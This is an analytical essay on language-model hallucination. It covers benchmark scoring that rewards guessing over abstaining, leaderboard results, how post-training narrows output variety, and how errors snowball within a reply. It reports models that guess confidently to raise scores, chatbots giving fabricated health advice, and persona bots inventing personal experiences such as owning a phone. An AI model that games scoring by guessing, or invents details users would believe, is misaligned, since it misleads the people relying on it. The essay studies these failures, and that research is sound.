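Keeping facts fixed helps only if the facts are correct, so this view also needs models that abstain when they lack the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The paper extends Kalai and Vempala's bound for calibrated models to cover prompts and abstentions. It argues that models still guess after post-training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 points on average, and even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

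Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$E = p - k(1-p)$$

This is positive only if $p > k/(1+k)$, so a model scores highest on average if it answers when $p$ is above that threshold and abstains when $p$ is below it. A test designer can set the threshold to $t$ by making the penalty $k = t/(1-t)$.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of a 30% guess |
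|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −6.0 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3. A model that gives October a probability of 0.60 should name the month if a wrong answer loses one point and abstain if it loses three.

Penalizing wrong answers can have a large effect on a leaderboard. For example, two models might each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 30% right. Ordinary scoring puts the guesser ahead, 72% to 60%, despite its 280 wrong answers. Subtracting one point per error lowers its score to 440 points, below the other model's 600.

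Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a hallucination. They therefore doubt that a few extra hallucination tests will help while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want the existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. One model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers, whereas a hidden threshold would favor cautious models under some penalties and bold ones under others.

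The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is less secure because Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't report training a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinates less. A threshold also helps only to the extent that the model's confidence is accurate. A model that wrongly gives November a probability of 0.99 will answer under every penalty in the table.

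### When "I don't know" is a good answer

A decade earlier, Li and colleagues designed their mutual-information rule to get rid of the reply "I don't know", which developers now often want chatbots to use more.

The two aims are compatible because the old models' "I don't know" had little to do with whether they could answer the question. When a model gives the same reply to a question about its name and a question about its age, the user learns nothing from it. An abstention is informative if the model abstains when its answer would probably be wrong and answers otherwise. The user then learns to look elsewhere for that fact and can put more trust in the answers the chatbot does give.

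The proposal by Kalai and colleagues makes this testable. A tester can raise the stated threshold and compare the model's accuracy and error rates at each level. The remaining answers should become more accurate if the model abstains more often on questions it would have got wrong, but their accuracy will stay the same if it abstains roughly at random.

What the chatbot adds when it abstains also matters. "It was in 1956, but I'm not sure of the month" is more useful than "I don't know", while "Comics have a fascinating history" avoids the question without admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking a question as other ways to signal uncertainty. They also warn that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as when a chatbot says it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. The FaithDial wizards' habit of following an admission with something relevant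 from the source is sensible, because it keeps the conversation going without making anything up.

### How often current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Each error in effect loses one point, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. The rest are mostly abstentions.

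When Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, published the first results in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Grok 4 from xAI had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude models did best on hallucination. The pattern recurred in spring 2026. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its peers, but it also gave wrong answers more often and declined to answer less often.

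By November 2026 the figures were far better. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. It can be wrong on at most 21% of the questions, so its net score must be at least 58. The scores aren't exactly comparable because the company had changed the questions, but it had removed ones that models found too easy, so the improvement is probably real. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates. Each gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and almost always avoids giving one to the rest.

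A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, however. Third place goes to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%, and in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis the lowest rate of all, 1%, belonged to a model with about a billion parameters. Two imaginary models illustrate the problem:

| On 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
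| Knowledgeable but bold | 790 | 105 | 105 | 50% | 68.5 |
| Ignorant but cautious | 100 | 36 | 864 | 4% | 6.4 |

The cautious model makes a third as many errors, but few people would want to talk to it.

Scoring rules have begun to move toward what Kalai and colleagues recommended. The October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, a general ranking of AI models by Artificial Analysis (2026), gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. The Decision Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in November, goes further by scoring confidence. A right answer scores between 50 and 100 and a wrong one between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence, so a confident error scores lower than a hesitant one. The index also lets models decline to answer in a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that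 had given no credit for abstaining. Another part presents 120 questions in several equivalent forms, for instance with the options reordered or a yes/no question negated, and measures whether the model's probabilities stay the same. This comes close to a direct test of whether facts stay fixed when the wording changes, though the test varies the user's wording rather than the model's.

These benchmarks ask short questions, and chatbots may behave differently when people ask for help. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* describes a study in which chatbots declined to answer only 2 of 250 health prompts and consistently sounded certain. The study predates the newest models, which may do better.

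### Replies that mix fact and invention

To keep facts fixed while everything else varies, a chatbot has to know which parts of its reply are facts. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, tried to teach models this distinction. They split replies from FaithDial into sentences and had three crowdworkers sort each one into one of four types:

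- agreement, disagreement and interjections (10.7% of the final dataset)
- suggestions and advice (8.4%)
- opinions, feelings and personal experiences (41.0%)
- objective information (39.9%)

Only the last type needs a factual check. Kamei and colleagues propose setting the other three aside before looking for hallucinations, so that a chatbot is no longer penalized for saying that it likes a costume. All three crowdworkers agreed on 60% of the sentences, and at least two agreed on 97%.

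The best classifier, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained on 1,000 of the 1,317 sentences, correctly sorted 88% of the remaining 317. GPT-4, without special training, correctly sorted 58%, about the same as a program that exempts every sentence from checking. But judging from its published scores, the Llama 2 classifier wrongly exempted about 15 of the 133 factual sentences in the test, or 11%, and any hallucinations in those sentences would have reached the user unchecked.

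Sentences that mix factual and subjective content are a particular problem, and they were common in the wizards' replies. The classifier got one wrong that begins with "I don't know", then states that "bamboo is the fastest growing plant in the world", and ends with a guess about whether there is enough of it. The crowdworkers' instructions exempted a sentence only if all of it was subjective, which is reasonable for such cases.

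A more basic objection is that replies classed as opinion or advice can also contain factual claims. A chatbot's "I absolutely love to surf" would pass as an opinion, although it is made up. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), apparently about the same health study, gives the example of someone asking which supplements are best for overall health. Jain and colleagues would presumably class this as advice, where replies should offer different viewpoints, but each recommendation depends on claims about what a supplement does. In that study, 32% of the answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones.

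Wording and facts can also affect each other, so an instruction that seems to concern only style can change what a model asserts. PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way* describes a study in which a request for short answers lowered the score of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for resisting hallucination from 84% to 64%. The study's creator suggested that a short answer leaves no room to point out a false assumption in the question and explain the error.

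### Users reward fluency

Benchmarks are only one source of incentives, because developers also train chatbots on people's preferences. If people prefer a smooth answer to an admission that the chatbot doesn't know, this training can reward guessing regardless of how benchmarks are scored.

A 2026 experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands suggests that style strongly affects how users rate chatbots. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that answered correctly. They may have missed the errors, or they may have marked the eloquent system down for its mistakes and up for its style by about the same amount. In either case, training on such ratings would not favour the accurate chatbot.

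*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) also reports that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who ran the study at Penn State University, found that a conversational manner weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. This is a problem for the view that wording can vary freely, because a livelier style may make the remaining false claims more convincing.

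People don't always prefer confident answers, though. In a 24-person experiment in Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot*, participants generally found confident answers more credible, but one lost trust at once when the chatbot was too assertive, and another found "I'm not sure" honest. Liao and Sundar also found that tools for verifying answers made users more sceptical. Such tools could make accuracy count for more in people's ratings, if people bother to use them.

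## Do narrower replies contain fewer errors?

Training on people's preferences tends to make a chatbot's replies more alike. If more variety means less accuracy, these narrower replies should contain fewer errors, which would make the loss of variety matter less. One way to test for this trade-off is to count a model's errors before and after its replies narrow. Another is to apply a method designed to reduce errors and see whether variety falls.

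### How much variety post-training removes

The most detailed measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters, whose developers published a copy of the model (a checkpoint) from every stage of training. The 13 checkpoints were the base model, which only predicts text, and three lines of descent from it:

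- **Think** (three checkpoints) learns from about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, then from preferences, then from rewards for answers that a program can check. It reasons in writing before it answers.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) branches off after Think's first stage. It then goes through the same kinds of training with examples from more sources, and it answers directly.
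- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) skips the examples and preferences and learns only from the rewards.

Each checkpoint generated 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries, stories and contested social questions. The main measure of variety was the average embedding distance between replies to the same prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

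| After training on | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 38% | 62% |
| Preferences | 34% | 39% |
| Checkable rewards | 38% | 34% |

The two assistants ended up about equally narrow, though they lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its having only two teachers. RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety on average. Sampling settings mattered far less than training. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1 to 0.6, with a looser top-p threshold, reduced its variety by only 11%.

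The average variety of wording, measured by a length-corrected version of distinct-n, rose from 0.43 in the base model to 0.58 in both finished assistants, although it fell on grade-school maths. Wording and embedding distance diverged most in story writing, where Think's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who asks Think for another story will probably get a similar one in different words.

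### Removing wrong answers or narrowing right ones

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, and losing that variety is not a drawback. If the base model dates the Flash's debut to October, the correct month, in ten replies and to other months in six, an assistant that always gives October is less varied but more accurate.

To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers. $D_a$ is the average embedding distance among all 16 replies, and $D_c$ is the same average among the correct ones only, for prompts with at least two correct replies. The share of the loss that remains among correct replies is

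$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{assistant}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{assistant}}}$$

A share of 0% would mean that the assistant lost only errors, and a share of 100% would mean that its correct replies narrowed as much as its replies overall. The table shows this share, calculated from the published scores for the finished Instruct model. MBPP and HumanEval consist of short programming problems, and IFEval tests whether a reply follows instructions about its form, such as a length limit.

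| Task | All replies, base → Instruct | Correct replies, base → Instruct | Loss remaining among correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

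The paper's summary gives 83.4% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the published scores, which imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The 38% may be the share of the loss that came from removing errors.

Either way, removing errors explains most of the narrowing on HumanEval and very little of it on IFEval. The HumanEval result is uncertain because the base model solved few of the problems, and its $D_c$ comes only from those it solved at least twice, which were probably the easier ones. IFEval checks only the form of a reply, so a "correct" reply may still contain many false statements. The method also can't be applied to stories, advice or contested questions, which have no list of correct answers and are closer to ordinary conversation.

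### Whether the narrower models made fewer errors

Post-training made the Olmo models much more accurate at maths, but it also taught them to solve problems better, so narrowing may explain only part of the gain. Majority voting, which returns the base model's most common answer out of 16, gives a rough estimate of that part. It shows how accurate the base model would be if it concentrated on its most likely answers without learning anything new.

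| Task | Base model, one answer | Base model, majority of 16 | Think, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 56% | 80% | 93% |
| Algebra | 50% | 59% | 77% |
| Geometry | 21% | 25% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Voting alone achieves about two thirds of Think's improvement on grade-school maths but only about a seventh on geometry, because the base model's most common answer there is usually wrong.

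Of the 15 tasks, TruthfulQA, whose questions cover popular misconceptions, is the closest to a test of factual errors. Think kept 21% of the base model's variety on this task and Instruct kept 33%, but neither was more accurate than the base model. Think scored 8.6% and Instruct 8.1%, against 10.0% for the base model. The chance of finding at least one correct answer among the 16 replies fell from 28.5% to about 19% in both. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models converge with high confidence on the misconception each question tests.

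The drop in single-answer accuracy is small enough to be chance, and the scores are probably this low because free-form answers were marked strictly. It is also unclear how much the claims in the answers narrowed. Another measure uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of replies agree, with 0 meaning that they entail each other, 1 that they are unrelated, and anything higher that they tend to contradict each other. On TruthfulQA, this measure was 0.97 for the base model, 0.90 for Instruct and 0.99 for Think. Replies that had similar embeddings may therefore have disagreed about as much as the base model's replies did.

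A cleaner comparison comes from switching off Think's written reasoning. On grade-school maths, the embedding distance hardly changed (0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without), but accuracy dropped from 93% to 75%. The same model was thus equally narrow in both conditions and made more than three times as many errors in one of them. (The paper concludes that variety did not recover on any task, but its own scores show that it doubled on one set of summaries, from 0.161 to 0.323, as the summaries got worse.)

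Accuracy can also improve without replies becoming narrower overall. One RL-Zero checkpoint, trained with rewards for working code, scored 66.5% on HumanEval, compared with 1.6% for the base model, and its replies were slightly more varied.

### Why preference training concentrates probability

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace much of the loss of variety to the formula behind preference training. The usual methods look for a model $\pi$ that maximises

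$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

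The rewards come from people's choices between pairs of replies. Under the standard model of such choices, if a share $p$ of raters prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$, the two rewards differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting this into the solution gives the odds of $y$ against $y'$ after training:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

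Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one of two replies, and the reference model gives both the same probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model produces the preferred reply 99.9999% of the time.

The formula doesn't account for whether the preferred reply is true. Suppose a model can say only that the Flash first appeared in October (probability 0.60) or in November (0.40). The raters don't know the date and judge by style. With $\beta = 0.1$, the result depends on their preferences as follows.

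| Raters who prefer the October reply | Probability of October after training |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9999994 |
| 55% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 45% | 0.17 |

If the November reply is slightly better written and wins 55% of the comparisons, a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 17%, although its replies become narrower and more confident. In practice, training stops short of this theoretical optimum, so the effect should be weaker.

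Slocum and colleagues tested the prediction about confidence on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After standard preference training, the model's probabilities for its answers matched its accuracy less well than before, as had also happened with GPT-4.

The penalty both keeps the model close to the reference and rewards entropy, meaning spread-out probabilities. Their remedy, soft preference learning, gives the entropy part its own weight, $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the odds after training are the square root of what they would otherwise have been. In the last row of the table, the probability of November falls from 0.83 to 0.69, so the error becomes less frequent but is still the most likely answer.

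In the multiple-choice tests, values of $\alpha$ slightly above $\beta$ improved both calibration and accuracy compared with standard training. This is good evidence that some of the narrowing did not improve accuracy. On chat prompts, the method balanced variety and quality better than raising the temperature did, on all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. However, none of the quality measures counted false statements.

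A narrow default would matter less if users could get other answers by asking for them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. As training went on, the models chose that side more often by default and became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer belonged to the requested side. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability. The experiments show how training narrows a model, but they don't show whether narrowing affects factual errors, because they involved values on which both sides can be reasonable.

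### Whether methods against hallucination narrow replies

The reverse test starts with the errors. HARPO's experiments give one reason to expect a cost, since rewarding faithfulness alone nearly halved the creative-writing score. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, examined three other methods, all of which leave the model's training unchanged:

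- **Chain of Verification** has the model draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft, answer those questions and then revise.
- **DoLa** uses the fact that a model computes its prediction in a series of layers. At each word, it finds the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one and subtracts the early scores from the final scores. The aim is to favour knowledge that emerges only in the later layers.
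- **Retrieval** adds the three most relevant passages from a collection of documents to the prompt.

Five models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters solved 199 programming problems under up to five restrictions on technique, and three of the models also wrote stories under up to 39 constraints. Banerjee and colleagues distinguished convergent creativity (meeting the requirements) from divergent creativity (producing something different). The table gives the approximate range of changes in divergent creativity relative to the same models without the method.

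| Method | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

The smallest model gained the most from Chain of Verification on code. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and the Qwen model gained 2% to 4%, and Mistral's change stayed near zero. DoLa's effect on code was mostly between −1% and −0.5% in three of the five models, which may be noise. Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method.

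These results count against the idea that every method for reducing hallucination makes a model less creative. But Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure hallucination in any of the outputs. They relied on earlier work, which tested other tasks, for the claim that the methods reduce it. If Chain of Verification removed no errors from these programs and stories, its gain in creativity wouldn't show whether making a model more accurate makes it less creative. It also isn't clear what would count as a factual error in a made-up story.

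The creativity scores also don't closely match what a chatbot's users would call variety. For code, the score is the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the roughly 30 human solutions to the same problem. A program that uses five techniques, one of them new, scores 0.2 whether or not it works. For stories, the score is the product of three distinct-n values, so a story scores higher when it repeats fewer of its own phrases, even if it resembles other stories.

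To find out why DoLa lowered the scores, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from each layer's activity whether an output would be creative. The early layers, which DoLa subtracts, predicted it best. The researchers then strengthened the five layers most linked to creativity and weakened the five least linked. This raised divergent creativity in the Llama and Qwen models without hurting convergent creativity. It may also have brought back the errors that DoLa was meant to remove, but the experiment could not detect them.

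### Bringing back variety with the base model

If post-training removes variety that the base model had, a developer could let the base model write part of each reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first compared base and assistant models by drawing ten replies to each of a set of open-ended requests from real chatbot users. On average, the base version of Llama-3-8B gave 8.1 replies with different meanings, and the assistant version gave 2.6. But a reward model scored the base replies at 1.3 and the assistant replies at 7.6.

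Much of the base model's variety was worthless. When asked to name one reputable job, it told a story about a film actress looking for a boy to cast, and in another reply it drifted into how to charge a wire. Some of the variety that Olmo's assistants lost on open-ended tasks may also have been worthless, but splitting answers into right and wrong couldn't show this.

Their method, BACo, runs both versions side by side and decides at each word which one writes next. The most successful rule works as follows:

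1. The assistant writes the first token.
2. At the start of each later word, the assistant takes over if punctuation or formatting comes next.
3. Otherwise, the base model writes the word if the probability of its most likely token is below a threshold, and the assistant writes it if not.
4. The reply ends only when stopping is the assistant's most likely next step.

With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the words and the replies become more varied. When asked for a reputable job, the assistant named data scientist in seven of ten replies and pilot in the other three. The jobs in BACo's replies included doctor, teacher, police officer, nurse anaesthetist and art conservator, but one reply contained only "Click here for more information".

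Wang and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 on the variety and quality it achieved across its range of settings, averaged over 22 pairs of measures. BACo scored 0.40, the best rival 0.26 and the assistant alone 0.19. Human annotators also preferred BACo's variety in 64% of comparisons on the real user requests. They rated its quality slightly higher than the assistant's, at 3.8 against 3.4 out of 5. But the researchers had matched the two systems on automatic quality scores, and the matched score was well below what the assistant had reached at its default settings on the user requests. The annotators may therefore have seen lower-quality replies that the assistant produced at a raised temperature.

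None of the open-ended tests measured factual errors. The tests judged quality by a reward model's score, the probability of the text under the assistant, or annotators' ratings of fluency, relevance and substance. The closest test to a factual check was grade-school maths, where BACo gave more varied solutions than the assistant at similar accuracy. That is encouraging, but a maths problem allows many routes to one answer, and a wrong step often makes that answer wrong, whereas a chat about comic books has no final answer that would reveal a false detail.

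BACo's rule may cause factual errors because it lets the base model write the next word when that model is uncertain, even if the uncertainty is about a fact and not the phrasing. Suppose the correct month is October, the base model gives it a probability of 0.60, and the threshold is 0.7. The base model would write the month and, with the researchers' sampling settings, get it wrong in about 35% of replies, even if the assistant would have given the right month. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would write the month. A router that also compared the two models' predictions with and without a source text, as the decoding methods for knowledge-grounded dialogue do, might avoid some of these errors.

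### What a test on conversations would need

The evidence shows that narrower replies don't always contain fewer errors. Concentrating on the most common answer helped the Olmo models at grade-school maths, where that answer was usually right, but not on TruthfulQA, where it was usually wrong. The effect of narrowing on a chatbot's overall accuracy depends on how often its most common answers are right in real conversations, which these studies don't measure.

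The comparison of decoding methods on FaithDial comes closest to answering this question, because it measured both variety and faithfulness in dialogue. Broader sampling reduced faithfulness less in newer and larger models. However, it measured variety with distinct-n, which ignores meaning, and it varied only the decoding method, which narrows replies much less than post-training does.

A better experiment would start from one open base model and vary how narrow its replies are, using temperature, ordinary preference training, soft preference learning at several values of $\alpha$, and BACo at several thresholds. Each version would generate 16 replies of similar length to each of the same turns from real conversations, some with a source text and some without. Annotators would split the replies into claims, check each one, and group those that mean the same. The experiment would then compare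 the versions by the share of claims that are false and the number of different true claims across the 16 replies. Adding Chain of Verification, DoLa and retrieval to the same set-up would test whether methods for reducing errors also make replies narrower, with errors and variety measured on the same text.

The researchers should also sort the turns beforehand by whether the base model's most common answer is right. If narrowing only makes the model favour its most common answers more strongly, it should reduce errors where those answers are right and increase them where they are wrong, and an average over both groups could hide the two effects. The test would need about 900 independent replies per version in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of replies with an error.

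## Does consistency across turns prevent errors or spread them?

Post-training makes a model more likely to give its most common answer. A chatbot that stays consistent across turns keeps to whichever answer it gave first in a conversation. This avoids contradictions, but once the chatbot has said something false, it must either repeat the error or contradict itself.

Suppose a user asks in the second turn which month the Flash debuted, then asks again in the ninth, and the model gives the correct answer, October, with probability 0.60. The table compares a chatbot that samples a new answer each time with one that repeats its first answer.

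| Chatbot | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Average number of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a fresh answer | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Repeats its first answer | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.8 |

Consistency concentrates false answers in fewer conversations without changing their average number. It also removes the contradictions that would have shown users in 48% of conversations that something was wrong.

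Whether consistency prevents errors or spreads them depends partly on whether the earlier or the later answer is more reliable. Staying consistent prevents errors when the earlier statement is known to be right, as with a persona that the developer wrote. Research on consistency in dialogue began with personas.

### Keeping a persona straight

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), Li, Galley and colleagues, who had devised the mutual-information rule against dull replies, addressed contradictions between a model's replies. One of their models said it lived in Los Angeles, then answered Madrid when asked for the city and England when asked for the country. The model had learned from many people's conversations, so each answer was typical of some speaker. To reduce such contradictions, the researchers had the model learn a vector for each speaker in the training data and used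 it as an extra input for every word of that speaker's replies.

PersonaChat, a dataset released in 2018 by a team from Facebook and the Montreal institute Mila, describes speakers in words instead. Crowdworkers chatted in pairs, each playing a character defined by about five sentences, such as "I have two dogs". A model trained on these conversations receives its character's sentences and can base its answers on them.

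The next step was to detect contradictions automatically. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2019), Welleck and colleagues built a dataset of sentence pairs from PersonaChat, each labeled by whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier trained on these pairs can compare candidate replies with the persona and the chatbot's earlier turns, and a ranking system can then rank contradictory candidates lower.

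Ranking helps only if the list contains a good reply. *Don't Say That!* (2020) therefore describes a way to make contradictions less probable during training. For a context $x$, which holds the persona and the conversation so far, the method uses a consistent reply $y^+$ and a contradictory one $y^-$. Its loss can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_t \log\big(1 - p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big)$$

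The first sum is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the consistent reply becomes more probable. The second, the unlikelihood loss, falls as the contradictory reply becomes less probable, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. It penalises confident contradictions most. Suppose the persona has two dogs and the contradictory reply is "I have no pets". If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 after "I have", that word adds $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30, to the second sum, compared with only 0.11 at a probability of 0.1.

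A model trained this way ranked consistent replies above contradictory ones much more often than a model with ordinary training did. The test only compared the probabilities of existing replies, so it doesn't show how the method affected variety in conversation. In other experiments in the paper, using the same kind of loss against repetition and overused words brought the model's word choice closer to people's. Suppressing contradictions therefore doesn't have to make wording duller, though by design it does remove variety of content on any point the persona settles.

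Other ways of enforcing a persona do reduce variety. In the PersonaChat tests by Daheim and colleagues, the model whose responses were most consistent with its persona also copied far more of the persona's wording than people did.

None of these methods checks replies against external facts. A penalty on contradictions makes a chatbot less likely to change an earlier answer, whether or not that answer was right. If the chatbot has wrongly dated the Flash's debut to November, for example, the penalty makes it less likely to give the correct month, October, later on.

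### A biography from five sentences

A five-sentence persona leaves most questions about a person unanswered. It may mention two dogs without naming them, and a user will probably ask their names. The crowdworkers who wrote the PersonaChat conversations could make up names to stay in character, so a model that imitates them learns to do the same.

Suppose the chatbot calls the dogs Barry and Iris. The names neither follow from the persona nor contradict it, so a penalty on contradictions has no effect on them. But to stay consistent, the chatbot has to keep using them. If each of ten replies adds two such details, the five original statements grow to 25. Any two of these might conflict, so the chatbot has to keep $25 \times 24/2 = 300$ pairs in agreement. Even if it does so perfectly, 20 of the 25 statements are extrinsic hallucinations, because the persona doesn't support them.

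Whether a chatbot's invented personal details matter depends on whether the user believes them. In a role-playing game, everyone knows that a chatbot's dogs are fictional. But a shopping assistant that claims to have owned a phone for two years gives customers a false reason to trust its advice, and repeating the claim consistently makes it more convincing. The FaithDial wizard avoided this problem by explaining that a bot can't surf.

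### Errors that need further errors

An invented dog's name does little harm to the rest of a conversation. An explanation is different because it has to support an answer, and when the answer is wrong, the explanation usually needs another false claim. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this within single replies by OpenAI's ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

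- **Prime numbers:** whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The right answer was always yes.
- **Senators:** whether any US senator represented a certain state and had attended a certain college. The right answer was always no.
- **Flights:** whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. The right answer was again always no.

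ChatGPT and GPT-4 each began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, then justified the answer. Zhang and colleagues point to theoretical results suggesting that models of this type can't reliably test whether a large number is prime or trace a route in the computation for a single token. The first word was therefore partly a guess, and the rest of the reply had to fit it. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly on average, and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

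GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors, although their product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. It also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that he had attended Bowdoin College. The researchers extracted the false claim from each wrong reply and had the same model check it in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

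These percentages probably overstate how well the models could tell true claims from false ones. Every claim the models checked was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On the prime numbers, a general tendency to answer "no" could explain both the first wrong answer and the later correct one. It can't explain the results for senators and flights, where the models first wrongly answered "yes" and then rejected their own evidence. Snowballing therefore seems to be real, though the researchers chose questions that were likely to cause it.

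Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. With this prompt, the models got every senator question right, and their error rates were at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong replies contained a snowballed claim. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then planned a route using the flight that didn't exist. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. The added randomness could change the opening word, but it didn't give the model any more computation before it answered.

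Many current models reason before they answer, so a hasty "yes" or "no" should be less of a problem, but errors can still build up over a long task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier steps and found that the model then made more mistakes of its own. This happened with larger models too, but reasoning before each step reduced the effect.

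These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who put a false fact at the start of GPT-4o's biographies and found almost no change in the accuracy of the rest. This is probably because few facts about Harrison Ford's career depend on his date of birth. The false factors of 9,677, by contrast, appeared only because the reply began with "No". An early error probably causes the most further errors when later statements have to justify it or build on it.

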